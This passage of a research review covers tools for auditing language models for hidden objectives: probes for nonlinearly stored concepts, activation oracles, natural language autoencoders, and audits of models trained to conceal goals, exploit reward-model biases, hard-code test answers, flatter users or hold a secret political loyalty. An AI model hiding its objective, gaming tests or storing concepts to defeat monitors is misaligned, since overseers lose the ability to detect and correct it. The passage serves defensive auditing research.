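- "Country" might be a logical combination of two other features, such as "food or person, but not both". The solver tried 21 pairs and three ways to combine each, and the best match agreed with the country labels 51.2% of the time, which is about what guessing gives.
- Texts that mention a country might cluster around one point, with the other texts around them. To test this, the solver assigned each text to the class with the nearer average and got 49.5% right.
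- The network might use the length of the activation vector. Texts that mention a country did tend to have shorter vectors, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

The second test can't show whether the country texts have a common centre, though the solver concluded from it that they don't. The test assigned each text to the nearer of two averages, which is a linear classifier because the points equally far from both averages form a flat boundary. Like a linear probe, it therefore fails on a cluster surrounded by other points. A better test would have measured each text's distance from a single centre and looked for a cutoff.

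Length had partly worked, which suggested that distance matters more along some directions than others. A quadratic probe can learn such a pattern. To limit the number of weights, the solver first reduced the activations to the eight directions along which they vary most, then fitted logistic regression to the eight values, their squares and their products. The AUROC rose to 0.973. With two directions it was 0.86, and with twelve it was about 0.99.

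A fitted quadratic probe is also easy to take apart. If one rotates the axes in the right way, the products disappear and the quadratic part of the score becomes a weighted sum of squares,

λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + … + λ₈(q₈·x)²,

where x is the activation vector, each q is a direction and each λ is its weight. The largest weight, −8.47, was more than three times the size of the next. Because it is negative, the score for "country" falls as a text moves away from zero along q₁, whichever way it moves. This one direction gave an AUROC of 0.944 by itself.

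The direction q₁ was close to the direction learned by the linear probe for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The solver therefore discarded the fitted quadratic, projected each text onto the food direction and squared the result. This number alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The network stores two facts on one axis, with food in the sign and country in the magnitude. All four combinations of food and country are about equally common in the data, so the network isn't relying on a correlation between them.

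### Three descriptions of the same code

A solver who finished in the top three described the code differently, as distance from the centre of a plane. The solver trained a neural network probe on a few weighted sums of the activations, with the weights learned during training. The probe was 97.3% accurate on "country" with two sums, 94.7% with one, and 96.7% with all 64 activations. The two sums define a plane in which the texts that mention a country form four small groups near the centre and the other texts lie further out. The angle around the centre predicts food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy but carries no information about country.

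The podium solver also tested whether the network uses this plane. Moving texts outward changed the network's answer from "country" to "no country" 99.2% of the time, and moving other texts inward produced the opposite change 82.1% of the time. The seven other answers changed in about 1% of cases. When the solver flattened the plane by giving every text the same average position in it, accuracy on "country" fell to 0.501, while the other features lost at most about two percentage points. The network therefore has no other copy of "country" that it can use. An unused copy could still exist, and finding one would take new probes trained on the flattened activations.

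A third solution calls the code a pure exclusive-or with food. This seems to contradict the failed search for logical combinations, but that search compared labels with labels, whereas the third solution is about how the network stores them. With round numbers in place of the real ones, the food axis looks like this:

| Text mentions | Position on the food axis | Average position, given food or no food | Difference |
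|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Food and a country | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| A country only | −0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | −2 | −1.1 | −0.9 |

The difference is positive exactly when the text mentions only one of the two, so the axis holds food plus the exclusive-or of food and country. Reversing the sign of the position for texts without food recovers "country". It gives 2, 0.2, 0.2 and 2, the magnitudes that the first solver squared. The third solution did this by multiplying the position by the sign of food, and the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 43% to 93%.

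So the first and third descriptions are of the same structure, and the plane adds a second dimension to it. Viewed edge-on, the plane becomes a line with the country texts in the middle, which explains why one weighted sum already works well. But the network seems to use the second dimension too. For each text, the podium solver calculated which change to the activations would alter the country answer fastest, which requires neither labels nor a probe. Two dimensions contained 97.3% of the variation in these changes, and they overlapped strongly with the probe's plane. The food axis is nearly as good as the plane for detecting "country", but the plane is safer for editing it, because a change along the food axis alone might not move some texts across the boundary.

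### Probing the neighbouring layers

An auditor who ran linear probes at every layer would have found "country" without any of this analysis. In the third solution, such probes reached 99% accuracy one layer before the puzzle's layer, 43% at that layer and 96% one layer after it.

The podium solver traced what happens in between. Each layer computes weighted sums and then applies an activation function that sets negative results to zero. Before the activation function, a linear probe could still read "country", almost entirely from 53 of the 64 neurons, which are negative for nearly every sentence. A probe on those 53 was 98.1% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a probe on the other 11. The activation function sets the negative values to zero, which deletes the linear copy. The distance code is present both before and after this step, with distance from the centre predicting "country" with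 93.1% accuracy before it and 94.8% after.

The next layer converts the distance back into a linear form. Each of its 16 most important neurons for "country" has a boundary line in the plane and becomes more active the further a text lies beyond it. The active sides face outward in different directions, so the sum of these neurons grows with distance from the centre. The podium solver suspects that someone deliberately trained the network to defeat linear probes at just the layer that uses the distance code.

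An audit should therefore run linear probes at every layer, using activations from before and after each activation function and normalisation step. In the small transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the truth signal was likewise readable on only one side of the normalisation. If a linear probe works at two layers but fails between them, the auditor should report the dip and run expressive probes there, even though the concept is no longer hidden.

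The sweep may work less well on a hidden objective. The puzzle's network has to output an answer about countries, and its last step is a weighted sum, so "country" must become linearly readable by the end. A language model doesn't have to output its objective, which might affect its choice of words only in combination with other facts. In that case, no layer has to store the objective along a direction.

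Transformers should be easier in another respect. Their layers add to the activations, whereas each layer in the puzzle's network replaces them. A linear copy in a transformer therefore stays readable unless later layers cancel it or add enough other material to obscure it.

### Stranger codes, and the probes that still read them

For the last task, solvers built networks with codes of their own. The table compares some of these with BlueDot's:

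| How the network stores "country" | Measure | Linear probe | Another probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero on the food axis (BlueDot's network) | AUROC | 0.487 | 0.987 (neural network) |
| In two patches, with the other texts between them | AUROC | 0.519 | 0.974 (neural network) |
| In a single cloud | AUROC | 0.650 | 0.974 (neural network) |
| On the inner of two nested spheres | AUROC | 0.620 | 0.9997 (distance from the centre) |
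| On the inner of two nested spiral tubes | AUROC | 0.599 | 0.993 (distance from the tube's core) |
| At an address that other features determine | Accuracy | 0.636 | about 0.99 (quadratic) |

Each of these codes was readable by some nonlinear probe. But the probe for the spheres and tubes had the right shape built into its formula and read only the three activations set aside for the code, so its score doesn't show that a general-purpose probe would have found the code in the full layer. The linear scores also need careful interpretation, because the solver for the network with two patches aimed to defeat linear probes only on the two dimensions set aside for "country", and a linear copy could survive elsewhere.

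In 2023, *LEACE* left open whether training could get around a ban on linear information by storing a protected attribute in a completely nonlinear way. These small networks come close, but in most of them a linear probe still does somewhat better than guessing. An auditor who tried expressive probes whenever a linear probe's AUROC reached about 0.6 would have looked further at the cloud, the spheres and the tubes, but not at BlueDot's code or the two patches, where the linear probe was close to guessing.

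The address code is the most elaborate. The podium solver used 8 of the 64 activations as lockers, in pairs. Three other features (whether the text is a question, contains a number and mentions a colour) jointly select one locker, which holds the value for "country". Its partner holds the opposite value, and the other lockers stay neutral. The selected locker held the correct value for 99.0% of test sentences, and overwriting it and its partner flipped the network's answer 94.5% of the time. Overwriting a pair that the address had not selected still flipped the answer 28.7% of the time, so the network doesn't use only the selected pair.

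A probe may not need the full address to read such a code. If the 8 lockers form 4 pairs, and two addresses share each pair with the roles swapped, the probe can subtract the second locker from the first in every pair and add up the differences. Neutral pairs contribute nothing, so the total gives the value for "country", except that its sign depends on which member of the pair the address selected. If one of the three features determines which member that is, multiplying the total by this feature recovers "country". This calculation is a product of two weighted sums, which a quadratic probe can learn.

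If the unused lockers held unrelated values instead, the shortcut would fail. An exact polynomial would have to multiply the chosen locker's value by all three address features, which takes degree 4, so a quadratic probe should do much worse. A serious test would include a code like this.

An early version of the nested spheres shows why testers must check that a network uses what they planted. Distance from the centre predicted "country" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, so the code was present. But a linear probe on the layer did equally well, and when the solver replaced the sphere's values with those typical of the other class, the network's score for "country" changed by only 0.02. The network was using a linear copy of the feature rather than the spheres. In the final version, the same replacement changed the score by 3.5, and setting the three sphere activations to zero lowered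 the network's AUROC for "country" to 0.53. A probe on the remaining 61 activations scored 0.57, so they still carried some information about "country". The average AUROC over all eight features also fell from 0.998 to 0.967.

The team behind the exclusive-or description stored sentiment in the change from one layer to the next, using two reserved dimensions in which one class forms a ring and the other sits at its centre. They called the result completely invisible to linear tools, but that is true only of a probe restricted to those two dimensions. The team's own measurements show that linear probes could read sentiment from every full layer and from the full change between layers. When they put a ring into an ordinary layer shared with the other features, a linear probe on that layer still scored 0.93. An auditor running standard probes would have found the sentiment information without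 noticing anything unusual.

Several of these codes use individual activations, which may make some probes look more capable than they are. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* points out that a probe restricted to a few chosen squares and products can stop detecting a concept when the axes rotate. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the product x₁x₂ into (y₁² − y₂²)/2, where y₁ and y₂ are the new coordinates. An auditor who squares each activation but ignores products to save compute would detect the code in the new coordinates but not in the old ones. Testers can reduce this dependence on the choice of axes by planting each code along random directions.

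### Nothing comparable for language models

All these networks are tiny, and "country" is not a safety concept. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test that plants a nonlinear activation code for a concept such as lying in a language model. *AuditBench* (2026) includes language models with planted hidden behaviours, but not with planted activation codes.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, came closest to this test. They trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, while still answering in plain English. They then applied the logit lens, which uses the model's own output weights to see which words its earlier activations favour. Combined with automatic paraphrasing, this recovered complete reasoning transcripts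 with substantial accuracy. However, the cipher was in the text the model wrote, and the logit lens is essentially a set of linear readouts, so its success suggests that the model still represented the plain words along directions. The result is encouraging for simple ciphers, but the experiment didn't test nonlinear storage.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) looked for information that only a nonlinear probe can read, without planting any. It tested whether probes could recover the answers to simple tasks from the activations of six language models, in 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens succeeded in 61 of them, and a slightly adjusted version of it succeeded in one more. A small neural network succeeded in another 5, and no probe worked in the remaining 5.

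The paper describes the information the neural network recovered in its 5 successes as nonlinearly encoded. That may be too strong, because the adjusted lens only rescales and shifts each activation. A linear probe trained on the same tasks without that restriction might also have recovered some of it.

The same experiment shows how easily an expressive probe raises false alarms. On a task about the colours of objects, the neural network probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. It reached 88% to 99% on a control task, matching or beating its score on the real task for every model. Without the control, the researchers would have concluded that all six models encode the answer. In a test of audit tools, the tools would make the same kind of mistake on the clean models, where the testers could count it.

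A planted test for lying would need more careful labels than one for countries. In ordinary honest conversations, the true answer is also the one the task calls for, so a probe trained on those conversations could track either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that in a yes-or-no task, a probe that tracks the answer the task calls for will score below chance on deceptive conversations, whether or not the model still represents the truth. Testers would have to know which of the two they had planted and include conversations where the two answers differ.

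The testers would also have more places to search for linear copies. The puzzle's network has one activation vector per layer, whereas a language model has one for every token at every layer and can move information between tokens. A code might be nonlinear at the end of an answer but have a linear copy three tokens earlier. The testers would need to run linear probes at every token and layer before calling the code nonlinear, and then use swaps to confirm that the model relies on it. The clean models should be copies of the same language model, trained further on harmless data for just as long.

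Finally, the auditors should work blind, receiving a mix of models with a planted code and clean models without being told the concept or the layer. This would measure how often they find the code in the first place. BlueDot's solvers knew that one feature was nonlinear and had labels for it, so their results show how well people can explain a code once they know it exists.

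## Tools that describe activations in words

A probe or a sparse dictionary can decode a concept only if its form roughly matches the way the concept is encoded, and an auditor usually doesn't know the encoding in advance. Some newer tools give the activation to a language model, which describes its contents in words. A language model can compute nonlinear functions, such as curved boundaries and products, so these tools don't need the concept to lie along a direction. Activation oracles answer the auditor's questions about an activation, while natural language autoencoders describe it without being asked a question.

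### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build an oracle from a copy of the model they want to study. To ask whether a chatbot's last answer was a lie, an auditor would:

1. Run the chatbot on the transcript and save its activations at a middle layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and the question.
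3. Run the oracle and add the saved activations at the placeholders, just after its second layer.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

In the third step, if h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the saved one, the new activation is

h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

so the saved activation is always rescaled to the length of the oracle's own.

An untrained copy does badly at this, so the researchers trained it on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about instructions the chatbot received before the conversation, such as which tone to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the third kind, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the ones the activations belong to. These examples need no labels, so any text can supply them.

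They then tested the oracles on previously unseen models that had been trained to keep secrets. In one test, twenty models each hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a model that follows hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method scored 52%. The best black-box method, which starts a sentence such as "The secret is..." and has the model finish it, beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

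The oracles did worse on a test adapted from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, then gave the oracles activations from a sentence containing only a name. The oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from open models, although those models answered over 80% of questions about these facts correctly when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty.

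Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reported in August 2026 on oracles for much larger models. They also trained one for Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to predict the model's behaviour and reconstruct its input. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared this oracle with other ways of detecting five kinds of misbehaviour, including lies told under pressure and cheating on coding tasks:

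| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same model, trained to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role | 0.907 |
| Asking the model after training it to be honest | 0.864 |
| A more capable model that reads only the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original model | 0.776 |

On average, the auditor would have done better by having a strong model read the text. However, the cheating test has only 40 examples, and the comparison includes no models trained to have a hidden objective, the case where reading the text should help least.

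### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

The natural language autoencoder needs no labelled answers. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, it consists of two further copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
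2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads these passages and outputs a vector.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when this vector is close to the original activation h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average one. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Before this training starts, both copies learn from summaries of texts written by another model, which brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Without that step, some early runs drifted into garbled text even as the score rose. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

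Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a translated English prompt with an answer still in the original language.

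In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which uses dictionary features rather than the autoencoder, supported this. References to deception appeared only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

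They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of those tokens' activations referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

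### The deliberately misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model whose hidden objective was already known. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it expects a higher score. An auditing agent, itself a language model, succeeds if it discovers that the audited model knows it is exploiting flaws in the scoring.

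Agents with an autoencoder could succeed without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably observed with earlier tools. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only its first stage, where a simple search found the invented study. A sparse dictionary trained on the same generic text as the autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition.

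The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. The successful autoencoder read activations from a layer just before the model's midpoint. Descriptions from autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor who used only the later layer would have seen the odd behaviour but missed the reason for it.

### Would they read a nonlinear code?

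Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that autoencoders "may in principle" read information stored nonlinearly. No one seems to have published a direct test of either tool on information stored this way. The misaligned model doesn't provide one, because earlier work had already found a dictionary feature for reward-model bias in it, so at least part of that knowledge lay along a direction. Dictionaries trained on text that included the invented study had also helped agents succeed. In this benchmark, the autoencoder probably overcame the rarity of the concept in its training text rather than a nonlinear encoding.

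There is good reason to expect verbalisers to have some success with nonlinear codes. If a chatbot uses such a code, its later layers must be able to decode it, and the verbaliser starts as a copy of those layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the activation at a large scale, which they suspect carries it almost unchanged through the early layers to layers that can decode it. A verbaliser might then decode an onion code the way the chatbot does, though it would still have to put the result into words.

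Both tools rescale each input activation to a fixed length, which erases only the information held in the length of the whole vector. In the earlier example, x is −0.2 or 0.2 for lies and −2 or 2 for honest answers. If the layer held nothing else, every value would become −1 or 1, and the classes would be indistinguishable. A second activation that is always 1 would preserve the difference, since lies would become about (±0.20, 0.98) and honest answers about (±0.89, 0.45). Most transformers also normalise the input to each layer, so a code that relied on length alone would be hard for the chatbot itself to use.

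The training objective is a more serious obstacle. Suppose activations have length 1 and a record of lying adds a component of length 0.1 in one text out of 1,000. Omitting the record from the description adds 0.01 to the squared error on that text. If the total variance is close to 1, this lowers the average fraction of variance explained by only 0.00001, while the autoencoder already leaves 0.2 to 0.4 unexplained. The objective therefore does little to encourage descriptions that mention the record, whether its encoding is linear or not. A nonlinear encoding is probably also harder to learn to describe.

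This obstacle can be overcome, as it was with the misaligned model. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned reward-model bias even though its training text contained none of the invented documents. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained the relevant knowledge. An auditor should also start the verbaliser from the audited model rather than from a related model that may lack the goal.

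An oracle's behaviour depends on its training questions, few of which resemble "What is this model hiding?". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can fail to report particular concepts. It distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can express it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same concern about a model with a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when a mechanistic tool can detect it.

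A direct test would need a language model with a planted nonlinear code for lying. Testers could ask an oracle about lies and compare its answers, along with the autoencoder's descriptions, to the results of linear and quadratic probes at the same tokens. They should train one oracle on the original model and another on the model with the code. An oracle trained only on original models, as Karvonen and colleagues' oracles were, might fail because the code is new to it rather than because it is nonlinear.

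### Answers from context and answers from nowhere

Tools that describe activations in words are the most expressive probes an auditor is likely to use, and they have their own knowledge of the world. An activation oracle may recover the sentence "The capital of Italy is Paris" from a chatbot's activations and use its own knowledge to judge the sentence false. Its answer would be right even if the chatbot had no record that the sentence was false. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this text inversion and notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

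An oracle may also answer without using the activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked one about topics that Chinese models censor, and its answers were as good or better with no activations inserted. They also asked which number a model was about to output for a simple sum, where recovering the text doesn't directly give the answer. The oracle gave the same numbers whatever the sum, even for 1 + 1. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, oracles also couldn't reliably tell when a model had changed its answer to please the user without mentioning it. The oracles did better at detecting slight steering before it showed in the text.

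Autoencoders also produce false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. A reconstructor can learn to associate this title with Korean history, so the false detail may not make the reconstruction worse. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is general, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it.

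A description can identify an activation without capturing everything in it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a related system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better.

Better reconstruction doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) applied the same method to three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A variant of the method, Flow-NLA, limited the increase. In either case, an auditor can't tell from a reconstruction score of 0.8 how many of the claims are true. The error rates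 in these studies also cover only claims that someone can check against the text. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model believes, which are the ones an audit needs.

### Checks before believing a description

A control task with arbitrary labels is awkward for a tool that answers in free text, but an auditor can compare its answers under different inputs:

1. Ask the oracle the same question with no activations, and again with activations from an unrelated conversation. If the answers are as good, they don't come from the activations.
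2. Compare the oracle with an ordinary language model of similar ability that reads only the transcript.
3. Compare the answers for a model with a hidden objective and for its honest twin on the same transcript.
4. Reword the question. Simple rewordings moved the scores of the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained by about 10% in either direction.

The third check comes closest to the claim an audit needs, and the auditor can run it on test models before the real one.

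Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes in autoencoders' descriptions more than details, and claims that recur at several tokens more than isolated ones. Among the claims they could check, broad themes and recurring claims were more often true. Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

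The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code in which ordinary words carry other meanings. The researchers looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction quality fell only slightly, which is evidence against such a code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor, which could not have learned the code because it was not trained alongside the verbaliser.

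An auditor can test a suspicious description by editing it. In one experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward. When the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

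This kind of edit may work better on nonlinear codes than ordinary steering does, because the reconstructor can produce a different vector for each text. In the exclusive-or code, the two kinds of lie need opposite edits. A reconstructor that had learned the code could produce both, but averaging the edits over texts would cancel them out.

Descriptions that never mention lying are weak evidence of honesty, partly because the auditor can read so few of them. Describing the activations at one token takes about 500 tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. If descriptions would reveal a lie at only 20 of a transcript's 2,000 tokens and the auditor samples 50 tokens at random, the sample misses all 20 about 60% of the time. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected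 it was being tested. The sampled descriptions showed this suspicion less often than the text did, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the admission gave no sign of it.

The auditor can reduce this risk by sampling more densely around the answer in question and by running low-compute probes over every token to decide where to look. A probe that misses the code won't flag the right tokens, so some of the sample should stay random. As with a sparse dictionary, the auditor should also probe the residue h − ĥ for information about lying that the descriptions leave out.

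## Adding behavioural and black-box audits

A hidden objective can do harm only through what the model outputs, such as an answer, a line of code or a command to another program. A harmful objective must therefore make the model's output differ from a harmless model's on at least one input. This is true whether the model stores the objective along a direction, as a distance from a centre or in a form that nobody has thought of. An auditor who reads outputs doesn't need to know how the objective is stored, so behaviour is a useful second source of evidence when the tools for reading activations may miss some encodings.

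The auditor still has to try an input that makes the objective show in the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000. A random sample of 4,100 conversations, about as many as in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, would contain no misbehaviour about two thirds of the time. Auditors improve their chances of finding misbehaviour by choosing suspicious scenarios, but only for triggers they can think of.

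Outputs can also be hard to interpret. The same denial of a hidden goal can be honest from one model and false from another, so researchers have tried probes on such denials. Even obviously odd behaviour can have several causes. A chatbot that puts chocolate in savoury recipes may be pursuing an objective, or it may have picked up a habit from its training examples. Unlike the habit, which stops at recipes, an objective may lead to quite different behaviour elsewhere.

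### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to audit a model whose objective only its trainers knew (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). This was the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers later used to test natural language autoencoders. It aims to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, and these beliefs come from the documents about an invented Oxford study.

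The trainers checked that the model had learned an objective and not just a list of habits. It exploited five of the study's 52 biases although its training had never rewarded it for doing so, and it sometimes exploited new ones described only in a news article in the prompt. When a user asked about its hidden goal, it replied that it had none.

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model through an interface, as an outside auditor might. To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the biases and identify more than 90% of them.

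| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse dictionaries | A dictionary entry for reward-model bias | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse dictionaries | Odd behaviours, then the same kind of entry | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no dictionaries | Odd replies, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Never found the objective | Over 70 |

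The three successful teams all made their breakthrough by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in a training corpus of 4.5 million. Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI that "exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which dictionary entries it activated. After almost 200 entries, the researcher reached one for reward-model bias, and the training texts that activated it included some of the invented documents.

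Team 2 began by chatting with the model and collecting its strange behaviours, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. The team looked for dictionary entries that were active during those behaviours. When the team finally listed the behaviours in a prompt, the eighth most active entry was about reward-model bias.

Team 3 never used the weights. It wrote the opening words of the model's replies, as if the model were making private notes on what not to mention, and let the model continue. In hundreds of continuations, the team noticed repeated references to reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the data for these terms when another search, for the names of two invented people, found one of the documents.

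Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the odd behaviours and never explained them. It couldn't rule out that training had rewarded each behaviour separately, which the training data would have shown to be false. But the model would describe the Oxford study to anyone who asked about it, and Team 3 had learned of the study from the model's replies alone. So Team 4 could have succeeded, but it had far more hypotheses to search through.

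### How much credit the internals deserve

The table makes the dictionaries look better than they are, because the 1.5 hours is the time of the fastest member of a larger group. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team, and the organisers split it after a member in New York solved the puzzle before most colleagues in California had woken up.

Marks and colleagues at first thought that Team 1's dictionary had uncovered hidden knowledge in the model. Then they tried a semantic search, which uses a small, separate language model to find the documents closest in meaning to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't reveal knowledge in that model. The dictionary entry may likewise have responded only because the sentence resembled documents about AI behaviour.

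In other cases the dictionary revealed what the search missed. An example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with needless chocolate, activated entries for reward-model bias but was usually a poor search query. The researchers also examined the token that marks the start of the model's turn in 100 ordinary chats. Of the 83 entries active there more than 90% of the time, two were about reward-model bias. This is the study's best evidence for reading internals, because the bias was detectable before the model had written anything. An auditor who relied on outputs would have had to find a question that triggered the behaviour.

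The researchers already knew the objective when they ran these follow-up tests, so a blind auditor might not have thought of them. The dictionaries also depended heavily on the data, because their training corpus included the invented documents and the auditors interpreted entries by reading the texts that activated them. No team had the weights without the data, so the game can't show what auditors could have found from the internals alone. I think most of the success came from the data. The game also doesn't test the blind spot for nonlinear encodings, since the dictionary entries that helped are directions.

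### Fifty-six models and one automated auditor

Four teams are too few to rank auditing tools. *AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the audit as often as the researchers like. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version always flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and none readily discloses its behaviour.

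The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it gets one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The best tools came from the auditing game. One makes the model continue plain text instead of answering in a chat, one makes it write the user's next message, and one writes the start of its reply. On their own they didn't help, mostly because the agent used them rarely or badly. They helped a great deal in "scaffolded" form, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts for the tool and the agent reads all the results:

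| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text, scaffolded | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2 |
| Starting the model's reply, scaffolded | 51.6 |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

White-box tools helped in one of the four groups of models, those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. In this group, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool, though scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%. For models that had learned from example conversations and received the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. For models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

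The agent sometimes had the evidence and failed to use it, so a nonlinear encoding isn't needed to explain these weak results. For example, one model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The agent saw dictionary entries about the format of competitive programming problems but kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty also made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might get better results with the same tools.

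Two models show how the tools complement each other. The first is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse dictionary, in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with either of two scaffolded tools. The second gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped here, but when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This suggested the trigger, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

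All 56 models have something to find, and the agent must always guess, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. An auditor also needs a fair comparison before crediting a white-box tool. *Pando* (2026) points out that such a tool may seem to help only because it leads the auditor to ask better questions. It therefore compares each white-box method with a black-box method that has the same budget and transcripts. When models explained their own behaviour faithfully, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method.

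### A loyalty too narrow to find by asking

Many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* appear in ordinary conversation. In 60 of 64 runs, the agent identified the model that shows strong concern for animal welfare just by chatting with it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that misbehave much more rarely. These models, versions of Qwen 2.5 in three sizes, are secretly loyal to one politician. When a user expresses extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant.

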